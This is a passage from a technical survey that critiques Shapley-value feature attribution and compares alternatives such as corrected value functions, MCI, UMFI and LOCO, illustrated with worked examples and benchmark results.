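The Shapley values are −0.04 for "child", −0.17 for "fever" and −0.29 for "injury". Injury therefore gets about seven times as much weight as being a child, although injury never affects which ward a child goes to. The marginal contributions of "child" (−0.5, −0.25, 0 and +0.5) nearly cancel. "Injury" has an effect only while the patient might still be an adult, but both of its non-zero contributions are negative, so they do not cancel.

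*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that the cancellation can be complete, so that a relevant feature scores exactly zero while an irrelevant one does not. Changing to a baseline value function doesn't prevent this. In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, a model outputs 1 if its first feature is 1, and otherwise outputs twice its second feature. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), v is 0 for the empty set, 1 for the first feature alone, 2 for the second alone and 1 for both. The first feature scores 0 even though it guarantees the output, and the second scores 1.

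These failures don't depend on treating class numbers as quantities. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features. In a four-feature decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

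### Three properties and a corrected score

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the value function for these results and keep the Shapley value. They propose three properties that a value function should have.

- Value independence: changing the model's output values leaves the scores the same, as long as the output under explanation stays different from all the others.
- Compliance with feature relevancy: a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.
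- Numerical neutrality: the value function works whether the outputs are numbers or categories.

The first two properties mention scores, so strictly speaking they restrict the value function and the Shapley value together.

The hospital example shows why value independence matters for categories. Suppose the hospital swaps the numbers of wards 0 and 3 and changes nothing else. The child goes to the same ward as before, for the same reason. The standard scores become −0.54 for "child", 0.08 for "fever" and 0.33 for "injury", so "child" moves from last to first when the features are ranked by absolute score.

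The corrected value function is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the child, v(S) is 1 exactly when S contains "child", so the corrected scores are 1, 0 and 0. An adult with a fever and an injury goes to ward 3. Age and injury together guarantee this, so those two features score 1/2 each. For an adult with a fever and no injury, only all three features together guarantee the prediction, so each scores 1/3.

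This function has all three properties. It satisfies value independence and numerical neutrality because it uses the outputs only to check whether they match the prediction. It also complies with relevancy, because adding a feature to a set that guarantees the prediction never removes the guarantee, so v is monotone and every marginal contribution is 0 or 1.

If feature i contributes 1 to some set S, then S ∪ {i} guarantees the prediction and S alone does not. Removing unnecessary features from S ∪ {i} leaves an abductive explanation, which must contain i, since otherwise S alone would guarantee the prediction. Conversely, if i belongs to an abductive explanation, it contributes 1 when it joins the other members. Its score is then positive, because no contribution is negative.

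A less drastic repair is to let v(S) be the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S are fixed. SHAP can estimate this if the analyst replaces the model's output with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. Létoffé and colleagues tried this change on six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But the repair offers no guarantee, because for a yes-or-no classifier it changes nothing essential and the known failures remain.

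### Several scores can respect relevancy

The corrected value function resembles the ones that political scientists use to measure voting power. A set of features that guarantees the prediction corresponds to a coalition with enough votes to win. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that voting theory has many measures of power, and that earlier proposals for scoring features using abductive explanations match some of them.

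These measures can disagree even when they use the same explanations. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has both savings and a steady job. For an applicant with all three, the abductive explanations are {guarantor} and {savings, job}.

| Rule | Guarantor | Savings | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the corrected function | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
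| Holler–Packel index | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Deegan–Packel index gives each abductive explanation the same total and divides it equally among the features in it. The Holler–Packel index counts how many abductive explanations contain a feature and scales the counts to sum to 1. All three rules give an irrelevant feature zero, so relevancy doesn't distinguish them, and Shapley's axioms are still needed to choose one.

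Corrected scores are also difficult to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for some Boolean circuits whose standard SHAP scores can be computed quickly, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores from random feature orders. For complex models, it uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction.

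If the sample is the training data and no other case shares any value with x, that shortcut lets every non-empty set pass the check, so all features get the same score. Conditional expectations computed directly from training data have the same problem.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how well the two programs agreed on the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers, about 0.7 on another, and below 0.55 on the remaining nine, including 0 on images of handwritten digits.

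They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. The comparison is too weak to support this because it uses nuSHAP as the standard. It shows that changing the value function often changes the ranking, which matters a great deal to users of these tools, but it gives no independent reason to trust either ranking.

### Relevancy as one meaning of importance

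Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a feature with no role in guaranteeing a prediction should have no importance. This is their answer to the possible objection that standard scores and logical relevancy measure different things. They also support this by showing that the smallest sets of changes that alter a prediction never include irrelevant features. For instance, changing "child" to "adult" is enough to move the child to another ward.

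This support is less independent than it looks, because a known theorem shows that the features in abductive explanations are exactly those in minimal sets of changes. The result about changes therefore restates the definition of relevancy in different terms, and someone who doubts that relevancy is the right test has no new reason to accept it.

The standard score can reasonably be defended when the output is a real quantity. Suppose the hospital rule predicts days in hospital instead of ward numbers. Every child stays one day, and the average stay is 1.5 days. A nurse who learns only that a patient has no injury should lower her estimate from 1.5 days to 1. If she already knows that the patient is a child, learning this should not change her estimate. The standard score averages over both situations, so it gives "injury" some credit for explaining why this stay is shorter than average.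 The critics are right about ward numbers, where this defence fails because an average ward number has no meaning.

Relevancy has the opposite weakness, because it discards the size of an effect. For example, a model of house prices might add $100,000 for a garden and $1,000 for a new front door. For a house with both, guaranteeing the exact price requires both features, so the corrected scores are 1/2 each. If each feature is present in half of all houses, independently of the other, the standard scores are $50,000 and $500, which most buyers would find more useful.

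For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues let the analyst choose a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. With a tolerance of $1,000, the garden alone guarantees the price, and the corrected scores become 1 and 0. The scores depend on the tolerance, and the three properties don't determine which tolerance to choose.

The corrected scores also lose the sign of an effect. They are never negative, so a doctor could not tell from them whether a patient's blood pressure raised or lowered the predicted risk of stroke. They sum to 1 for every prediction of a model whose output varies. In both programmes the scores still add up to v(N) − v(∅), as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires, but this is no longer the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction, which Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy was meant to explain.

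No value function can satisfy both lists of axioms. Suppose someone doubles all the outputs of a model. Different outputs remain different, so value independence requires the scores to stay the same. Under Yeh and colleagues' linearity axiom, the value function doubles, and so do the Shapley scores. Only scores of zero satisfy both axioms, and compliance with relevancy rules those out for any feature that matters to the prediction. Linearity suits the house prices, because quoting every price in half-dollars should double the scores, but doubling every ward number should leave the scores unchanged, so value independence is the better fit there.

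## The view that explaining data needs different axioms

The two programmes for repairing the value function both kept the Shapley value. Catav and colleagues instead keep a standard value function, predictive power, and replace Shapley's axioms, because they want scores that describe the world rather than one trained model.

For instance, an economist who studies pay wants to know that education matters, even if a model predicts pay almost entirely from each worker's last salary, which already reflects education.

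### Why a copy should not lower a score

Suppose the data in the three-feature example at first contain only A and C. Alone, A is worth 12 and C is worth 0, and together they are worth 18. A laboratory then measures more genes that the same mechanism switches on, and each is an exact copy of A.

| Copies of A in the data | Shapley, each copy | Shapley, C | MCI, each copy | MCI, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
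| 1 | 15 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 18 | 6 |

The disease is the same in every row, but with four copies the Shapley value ranks C above A. This is awkward for a biologist who suspects a particular pathway, because she will measure many molecules from it, and the extra measurements will lower their scores.

Partial copies have the same effect. In another example from Catav and colleagues, the feature X₁ equals the outcome, and every other feature has a correlation of 0.5 with X₁ and its own noise. Let v be the share of the outcome's variance that a set of features explains. The Shapley value of X₁ is 0.46 with ten other features and 0.11 with a hundred, and it approaches zero as their number grows. The average of many such features predicts the outcome nearly as well as X₁, so X₁ adds little once many of them are included. MCI gives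 X₁ a score of 1 and each other feature 0.25, however many there are.

Some researchers want redundancy to lower a score. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls importance subjective and notes that a practitioner may prefer to discount a feature that mostly repeats others. The score in *MCIR* (2026) measures only what a feature adds beyond its neighbours, so two exact copies both get zero when each counts as the other's neighbour. That would be useful to a hospital that wants to stop ordering unnecessary blood tests. For a biologist choosing genes to study, however, a zero for both copies would hide the mechanism behind them, so Catav and colleagues have the stronger argument in that case.

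### Three axioms and the proof

Catav and colleagues require that the value function v satisfies v(∅) = 0 and never falls when a feature is added. Predictive power meets both conditions in theory, but estimates from real data can violate the second. They prove that, for value functions based on classification error, the estimated MCI scores come close to the true ones with enough data, and that the amount needed grows only in proportion to the number of features and to the logarithm of the number of candidate models.

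They then state three axioms for the importance function.

- Marginal contribution: a feature's score is at least v(N) − v(N without i), its ablation score.
- Elimination: removing other features from the dataset never raises a feature's score.
- Minimalism: no importance function that satisfies the first two axioms gives any feature a lower score.

Elimination is the unusual axiom. A feature may look useless until it is combined with another, as when an outcome depends on whether two coin flips differ, so adding a feature can reveal another's importance. But once a gene has proved informative alongside some set of features, measuring more genes doesn't undo that evidence. The Shapley value violates this axiom, since adding B to the data lowers A's score from 15 to 7.

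Catav and colleagues prove by induction that only MCI satisfies all three axioms, but the argument also works without induction. For any feature i and any subset S that lacks it, deleting every feature outside S ∪ {i} leaves a smaller dataset in which i must score at least v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), by the marginal contribution axiom. By the elimination axiom, i scores at least as high in the full dataset. This holds for every S, so the score of i is at least its largest marginal contribution to any subset, which is its MCI score.

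For A in the example, deleting B leaves A and C. A adds 18 to C, so its score must be at least 18.

MCI satisfies the first two axioms because it is a maximum over all subsets, including N without i, and deleting features only leaves fewer subsets to choose from. It also satisfies minimalism, because every other score that satisfies the first two axioms is at least as large.

The uniqueness of MCI depends on the minimalism axiom. Without it, an analyst could double every MCI score, or give A, B and C the full v(N) of 18 each, and still satisfy the other two axioms. Catav and colleagues defend minimalism only as a way to remove this ambiguity. The first two axioms alone establish that MCI is a lower bound on any acceptable score, which is a weaker result than the uniqueness theorem suggests.

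### Which of Shapley's properties survive

| Shapley's property | What holds for MCI |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Holds |
| Null player | Holds |
| Efficiency | The scores in any subset S sum to at least v(S) |
| Additivity | The score for v + w is at most the sum of the two scores |

The weakened form of efficiency allows the scores in the example to sum to 42 when the full set is worth 18. To see why additivity fails, suppose there is a second outcome for which any single feature is worth 10 points and further features add nothing. A scores 18 for the first outcome, where it contributes most when added to C, and 10 for the second, where it contributes most on its own. If v is the sum of the two value functions, A contributes 22 on its own and 18 when added to C, so its score is 22 rather than the 28 that additivity would require.

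MCI also satisfies strong monotonicity, because if all of a feature's marginal contributions rise, so does the largest. It therefore violates only one of the three properties in Young's theorem, efficiency. If the data contain only two copies of a feature worth 12 points, efficiency and equal treatment force a score of 6 for each, although either copy would score 12 without the other. A score that stays the same when a feature is copied must therefore violate one of those two axioms, and treating identical features differently would be hard to defend.

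Catav and colleagues prove duplication invariance instead of assuming it. If the subset in which another feature contributes most includes a copy, replacing the copy with the original leaves the value unchanged. They also show that a feature's MCI score is never below its bivariate, ablation or Shapley score. They suggest reporting the subset that produces the maximum, which they call the feature's context; for A, this is C.

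A single score still doesn't show why a feature matters. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2024) splits the largest marginal contribution into three parts. The unique part is the smallest marginal contribution, the redundant part is the feature's value alone minus that minimum, and the synergistic part is the maximum minus the value alone. A's score of 18 splits into 0 unique, 12 redundant and 6 synergistic points, while C's score of 6 is all synergy. The hospital and the biologist can both get what they need from this calculation.

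### Tests of MCI

Catav and colleagues compared MCI with the bivariate score, ablation, the Shapley value and SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to the errors of one trained model. In their first test, the outcome was 3P + 2Q + R, where P, Q and R are independent random quantities, and the features were noisy measurements of these quantities. With one measurement of each quantity, MCI, the Shapley value and SAGE all ranked the three features correctly.

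With twelve measurements of P, four of Q and one of R, the Shapley value and SAGE reversed the true order and put R first. Their rank correlation with the true ranking was −0.68, while MCI's was 0.68. The twelve measurements of P are tied in the true ranking, as are the four of Q, so the correlation for a ranking without ties can't exceed about 0.69. MCI's order was therefore essentially perfect, and the bivariate score did just as well.

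The second test separates MCI from the bivariate score. The label was the sign of the product of three of the six numbers in the data, so no feature predicts the label alone and every bivariate score was zero. Adding two more noisy copies of the first number lowered its score under every remaining method except MCI. For each copy, the context MCI found was the other two numbers in the product.

They also used real data, gene measurements from 571 patients with four subtypes of breast cancer. Ten of the 50 genes are known to be linked to the disease, and the other 40 were a random sample. The first three columns below show how well the known genes fill the top places in the ranking, where 1 is a perfect score. The last column shows how much the ranking of the ten known genes changed when different random genes were included with them, where 0 means no change.

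| Method | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Bivariate | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 | not reported |
| Shapley | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| SAGE | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Ablation | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The gene data support MCI over the Shapley value, but they give little reason to prefer it to the bivariate score, which takes far less computation. The bivariate score ignores the other genes, so its ranking would not have changed. Catav and colleagues prove that the two scores are equal whenever features have diminishing returns, and the breast cancer data seem close to that case. The argument for MCI over the bivariate score depends on problems like the product of three numbers, where features are useful only together.

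Catav and colleagues found a similar result in a hospital dataset of 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections, where the task was to predict who would die. They scored the red blood cell count with and without five measurements that correlate strongly with it, such as haemoglobin. Adding the five raised its MCI score by 32% but cut its Shapley score by 46% and its SAGE score by 47%. No one knows the correct score here, so this shows only that MCI responds to redundancy in the opposite direction from the other two methods.

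### Ultra-marginal feature importance

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, accept the aim of explaining data but find three faults in MCI. It requires a trained model for every subset of the features. It misses interactions between correlated features, because a feature's best context tends to exclude anything that resembles it. It can also give importance to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome.

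An example from Harel and colleagues shows how the last fault arises. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, but the dataset doesn't record smoking. Doctors also recommend gum for earache, which has no connection with cancer. A gum chewer without an earache is therefore more likely to be a smoker, so earache improves a prediction of cancer that already uses gum, and MCI gives it a positive score. Every score that satisfies the marginal contribution axiom does the same, because removing earache from the full set reduces accuracy.

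Janssen and colleagues keep elimination and replace the other two axioms.

- Redundant information: adding a feature that the existing features already determine leaves their scores unchanged, and an exact copy gets the same score as the original.
- Blood relation: a feature has a positive score if and only if a causal path connects it with the outcome in either direction, or the two share a common cause.

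These axioms don't single out one score, because doubling all scores preserves them. Janssen and colleagues offer ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI), which satisfies them under certain conditions. To score feature i, they first transform the other features so that they are statistically independent of i but, together with i, keep all the information about the outcome. The score is the amount that i adds to the transformed features.

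In the earache example, a simple version of this step subtracts from each person's gum consumption the part that earache predicts. What remains depends on smoking and chance, so earache adds nothing to it and scores zero. In the three-feature example, removing everything related to A turns B into a constant and leaves C unchanged. A then adds 18 to C, so A scores 18. B also scores 18, and C scores 6. These scores match MCI's, but UMFI needs only two values of v per feature.

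Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI meets all their axioms if the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, v rises in proportion to mutual information, and the statistical dependences match the causal graph. If the data don't follow that distribution, related features still get positive scores, but unrelated features may too.

They tested two ways of removing dependence: linear regression and optimal transport, which reshapes each feature's distribution. In a simulation with a structure like the earache example, MCI gave more than half of the total importance to two unrelated features, while both versions of UMFI gave them almost none. In a second simulation, two correlated features interacted and two others didn't. MCI scored all four about equally, while UMFI correctly ranked the interacting pair first.

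They also returned to the 50 breast cancer genes and shuffled the values of the 40 random ones across patients, which destroys any real link with the disease. They counted a method as right about one of the ten known genes if the gene's median score over 200 runs was positive, and right about a shuffled gene if the median was exactly zero.

| Method | Share of genes classified correctly | Spread of scores between runs | Features scored in an hour |
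|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, contexts of at most two genes | 0.20 | 6.6% | 130 |
| UMFI, linear regression | 0.98 | 41.9% | 4,010 |
| UMFI, optimal transport | 0.82 | 28.5% | 3,000 |

MCI's 0.20 means it gave every shuffled gene a positive score. The test is hard for MCI because its score is the largest of many noisy estimates, which is almost always above zero. The methods ranked the ten real genes in a similar order, so a biologist who only wants a ranking would lose much less by using MCI than the 0.20 suggests. A biologist who wants to know which genes to discard has good reason to prefer UMFI. UMFI's weakness is that it has to make the other features independent of the one under study, and neither of its transformation techniques did so on a hydrology dataset with more shared information.

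### The conflict between local and global scores

Harel and colleagues propose two requirements to connect local scores with global ones. They also prove a separate conflict between explaining data and explaining a model that predicts the data perfectly.

- The global value of every subset S is the average of its local values v_x(S) over all cases x.
- The global score of every feature is the average of its local scores.

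They prove that no score can meet both requirements and the three axioms of Catav and colleagues.

1. Consider a population that consists entirely of copies of one case. Its global value function is that case's local one, and the average of its local scores is that case's score. The global rule and the local rule must therefore agree on every local value function.
2. Now mix two cases with value functions v₁ and v₂, in shares α and 1 − α. The global value function is αv₁ + (1 − α)v₂, and the global scores must be the same mixture of the two cases' scores.
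3. So the importance function must be linear. The three axioms allow only MCI, and MCI takes a maximum, which is not linear.

Two cases with two features, f₀ and f₁, are enough to show the conflict.

| | v(none) | v(f₀) | v(f₁) | v(both) | MCI of f₀ | MCI of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Case 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average value function | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

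Averaging the two cases' scores gives 1 for f₀ and 1.5 for f₁, but MCI for the average value function gives 0.5 and 1. In case 1, f₀ contributes most when it joins f₁, and in case 2 when it is alone. The local scores can use a different context for each case, while the global score must use the same context for both. MCI's global scores can therefore be lower than the averages, but never higher. The Shapley, bivariate and ablation scores are linear, so the theorem doesn't affect them.

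Harel and colleagues concede that someone could reject either the axioms or the averaging requirement. The averaging requirement seems easier to give up. A biologist who asks whether a gene is ever informative about a disease has no obvious reason to expect the answer to be an average over patients, and the axioms were never meant for single patients. Some value functions also have no local versions to average. AUC, for example, compares pairs of patients, so it isn't defined for a single patient.

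Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) in effect take this route in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They compute the largest gain separately for each input, without requiring the results to average to a global MCI score. They also keep one deployed model and fill in the missing features with background values, so their scores describe what that model uses.

A defender who wants local scores to average to the global score can drop the requirement that a local score depend only on the local value function. Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns*, find each feature's best context once for the whole dataset, then measure the feature's contribution to that context in each case. The local contributions average to the global maximum by construction. Some are negative, because a feature that helps on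 average can mislead in a particular case.

The two-case example shows a weakness in this solution. For the average value function, f₀ contributes 0.5 both alone and alongside f₁, so either context can be used. The local scores of f₀ in the two cases are 0 and 1 with the empty context, and 1 and 0 with f₁ as the context. The average is correct either way, but which case f₀ appears to matter for depends on how the tie in the population is broken.

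Giving up minimalism would also remove the contradiction. The sum of a feature's marginal contributions to all subsets is linear, and for monotone value functions it satisfies the marginal contribution and elimination axioms. It gives A, B and C scores of 30, 30 and 18. Without B, C scores only 6, so adding B, a copy of A, triples C's score. Giving up minimalism for linearity would therefore do little to help a defender of MCI who cares about duplicates.

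Harel and colleagues' own solution is to score sets of features instead of single features. They call a set separable if the value of any group of features equals the value of the group's members inside the set plus the value of its members outside. Every dataset has a unique finest division into separable sets. When each of these sets counts as one feature, the bivariate, ablation, Shapley and MCI scores are all equal, and local scores average to global ones.

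In their example, two duplicate features explain half of an outcome's variance and an independent third feature explains another third, so the pair scores 1/2 and the third feature scores 1/3. The method is less useful when features interact. In the example with features A, B and C, A is worth 12 alone and C is worth 0, but together they are worth 18. B behaves like A, so the only non-empty separable set is the full set, and its score of 18 doesn't help a biologist choose which gene to study.

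## The view that the axioms do not justify an explanation

Catav and colleagues replaced Shapley's axioms because they wanted to explain data. Other critics doubt that the axioms justify explanations of models either. They accept that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, but deny that a score with those properties necessarily lets people answer their questions about a model.

### What additivity and efficiency mean for a model

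In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) partly blame the additivity axiom, which the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein had already called "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Kumar and colleagues accept the axiom for models that add up separate feature effects, but find it much less helpful when features interact.

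Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and have an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full set of features has a nonzero value, and every feature gets an equal share of it. With three features whose values are 10, 2 and 0.1, the output is 2 and each feature scores 0.67. But adding 0.1 to the third feature would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by only 1%.

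When only the full set has a value, efficiency and equal treatment alone force equal shares, so this result doesn't depend on additivity. The equal scores also make sense as a measure of what happens when one feature is replaced with its average, since replacing any of the three would reduce the output from 2 to 0. They are misleading only if read as a guide to the effects of small changes.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to a fixed total, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that people explain things by dividing up a total. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow long wings if they live at certain temperatures and carry either of two mutations. Lipton argues that the temperature is the better explanation, because long wings require it but don't require either particular mutation. Shapley values can be computed for a long-winged beetle against a baseline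 beetle that has neither mutation and lives at an ordinary temperature. If the long-winged beetle has both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which agrees with Lipton. If it has only one, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so the scores no longer favor the temperature.

Scores can also mislead people who want a better result. Suppose a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so efficiency gives x a score of 2. She might conclude that raising x further would help, but any change to x would lower her output.

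Kumar and colleagues list questions that data scientists have: whether someone made an error when processing a feature, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, whether it is biased, and whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. They argue that Shapley values may prompt an investigation but don't directly answer any of these questions. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

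A defender can reply that efficiency is only meant to help explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction. A doctor may well want to know why a patient's predicted risk of stroke is 30% when the average is 10%. Kumar and colleagues object that the average may be an output that no real case has, as in the moving company example, where the average is 0.9 but the model outputs only 0 or 1. Using a real case as the reference avoids this problem. But each score still averages the effects of changing a feature under many combinations of the other features' values, so it doesn't predict the effect of any single change.

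### Choosing features by their scores

Analysts often rank features by Shapley value and keep those at the top. In the example with features A, B and C, the scores are 7, 7 and 4. An analyst who can keep only two features would therefore choose A and B, which are worth 12 together, even though A and C are worth 18.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen use toy games in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) to argue that the axioms can work against feature selection. In one game, three players share a taxi and get scores of 1, 3 and 6. Fares of 3, 7 and 10 along a single route would produce these scores, which seem fair to the passengers as shares of the total fare. If 3, 7 and 10 instead measured the predictive power of three features, the third feature alone would be worth all 10 points. The other two would add nothing to it but would still get 4 points between them.

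In another of their games, one player holds a secret. The scores are 2, 4 and 4, but the two highest-scoring players aren't the best pair. The following values, where H holds the secret, give the same result.

| Subset | none | H | P | Q | HP | HQ | PQ | HPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

H contributes nothing alone, 4 when it joins either P or Q, and 2 when it joins both. The Shapley value weights these three cases equally, so H scores 2. P and Q score 4 each by efficiency and equal treatment. The two top-scoring features, P and Q, are worth 8 together, while H with either of them is worth 10. An analyst choosing a pair cares only about the 4 points that H adds to one other feature, but the Shapley value averages this with H's contributions to sets she won't use.

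The best reply is that Shapley's axioms justify a division of credit, and choosing a set of features is a different task. Covert and colleagues found that methods that select features have properties similar to equal treatment and the null-player axiom, but seemingly none similar to efficiency or additivity. These properties don't single out one method. Someone who wants the best pair of features should therefore compare pairs directly. The toy games also don't count against the Shapley value as a way of dividing 10 points.

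Huang and Marques-Silva respond to a similar defence by citing how supporters have promoted these scores. In 2010, for example, Štrumbelj and Kononenko justified theirs partly by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. Many scientists now reason in the other direction, from a low score to an unimportant feature. They average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over their data and discard the features with the lowest averages.

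*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe with marginal expectations, because a feature can score zero for every case in the data even though the model depends on it. For example, suppose a model predicts how far each employee's bonus will be above or below average, in thousands of dollars.

| Town | Manager | Share of staff | Prediction |
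|---|---|---|---|
| North | no | 25% | −1 |
| South | no | 25% | 1 |
| West | no | 25% | 0 |
| West | yes | 25% | 0 |
| North | yes | 0% | 7 |
| South | yes | 0% | −7 |

Among real employees, the prediction depends only on the town. For an employee in North who isn't a manager, v is 0 with no features known and 0 with only her rank known. With only her town known, it is ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 7 = 1, because a quarter of the staff are managers. With both known, it is −1. Her town contributes 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so it scores zero. The contributions of town also cancel in South, and in West they are all zero. So town scores zero for every employee, and rank gets all the credit.

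The cause is the model's behaviour for managers in North and South, who don't exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, which creates such cases. In the example, managers in North and South then get town scores of 4 and −4, and the average absolute score for town rises from 0 to 0.5.

They prove that a feature with a low average on shuffled data can be dropped from the model with little loss. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values, no matter how inaccurate the approximation is. The result answers the objection for analysts who want to simplify a finished model. It doesn't help a biologist decide which two genes to measure, because the best pair may still include a feature with a low score.

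### Axioms for leaving one feature out

Statisticians have a simpler score called LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which is the ablation score measured in expected squared error. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) recommend a version of it over the Shapley value and question Shapley's axioms on two main points.

Their first objection is that the axioms refer to every subset of the features. Most subsets give poor predictors that nobody would use, so it is unclear why these subsets should affect a feature's importance. They also see no reason for importance scores to add up, especially when features interact. A LOCO score of 7.2 means that the error rises by 7.2 without the feature, but they find no comparable meaning in a Shapley value of 7.2.

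Some researchers had suggested that the Shapley value solves the problem of correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman test this with the outcome Y = βX₁ + γ(X₂ + … + X_d) + noise. The table shows the scores of X₁ when there are ten features, each with a variance of 1.

| β | γ | Features | LOCO | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | independent | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | independent | 0 | 0 |
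| 0 | 1 | identical | 0 | 8.1 |

Their formula, γ²d², would make the last score 100, but this can't be right, since the ten scores must sum to the explained variance of 81. The smaller number still supports their point. X₁ has a large Shapley value although it doesn't appear in the formula for Y. But this is less damaging than it looks, because no data could reveal which of ten identical features the formula contains.

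Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own. They let μ(x) be the expected outcome for a case with features x.

- Functional dependence: a feature scores zero if and only if μ doesn't depend on it.
- Correlation free: the score doesn't depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- Linear agreement: if μ is linear, each feature's score is the square of its coefficient.

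They admit that the third axiom is debatable. Plain LOCO violates the second and third. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and one has a coefficient of 2. That feature's LOCO score is 2² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.76. Dividing the score by 0.19, the part of the feature's variance that the other feature can't predict, gives 4, as linear agreement requires. This normalized LOCO can still depend on correlations when μ isn't linear.

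A third version, decorrelated LOCO, satisfies all three axioms. It takes the score the feature would have if it were independent of the others while μ stayed the same, and divides it by the feature's variance. Computing it requires predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur, and its estimates are more biased. Verdinelli and Wasserman call removing correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the normalized version.

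Supporters of the Shapley value have good answers to both objections. A feature can be important even if removing it from the full model has no effect, as the zero ablation scores of A and B showed. Normalized LOCO doesn't fix this, because for exact duplicates it divides zero by zero. To see what the duplicates can do, we need to test them in smaller sets of features. Shapley values also have a precise meaning, though it is harder to explain to a client than that of LOCO. A value of 7.2 means that when features are added in a random order, adding this one lowers the error by 7.2 on average, and the scores sum to the total fall in error.

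Linear agreement also makes scores depend on units. If an analyst measures height in centimetres instead of metres, its coefficient becomes 100 times smaller and its score 10,000 times smaller, while the Shapley value of predictive power stays the same. An analyst who accepts linear agreement therefore has to put all features on a common scale before comparing them.

Another difficulty is that a feature can get credit when it is unrelated to the outcome and helps only by cancelling noise, like earache in the cancer example. Suppose a blood test shows a patient's true level plus a machine error, and a second feature records the error. The best predictor of the true level subtracts the second feature from the first, so linear agreement gives both a score of 1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats crediting such features as a fault, and lists several methods that do it, including the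 Shapley value, SHAP and LIME. That judgement suits a scientist looking for causes of disease, but an engineer checking what a model uses would want these features to get credit.

### What a score reveals about a model's behaviour

People often use scores to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, such predictions can be no better than random guessing. The group includes SHAP with marginal expectations and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

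- Complete: the scores satisfy efficiency, with the average output over the baseline cases as the starting point.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature affects the output in one way, g₀, or another, g₁, when it moves by at most δ from its current value. For instance, g₀ may be rising and g₁ falling. She can use any rule for deciding, as long as it relies only on the scores. Let specificity be the probability that she correctly concludes g₀, in the worst case over all models that behave like g₀. Let sensitivity be the corresponding probability for g₁. The theorem says that for every complete and linear method,

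specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin achieves equality, with 50% for each. The theorem has two conditions.

- The feature can vary continuously in an interval that extends beyond the range of δ, and some baseline cases lie in that interval but outside the range.
- The possible models include every function that behaves like g₀ or g₁ within the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

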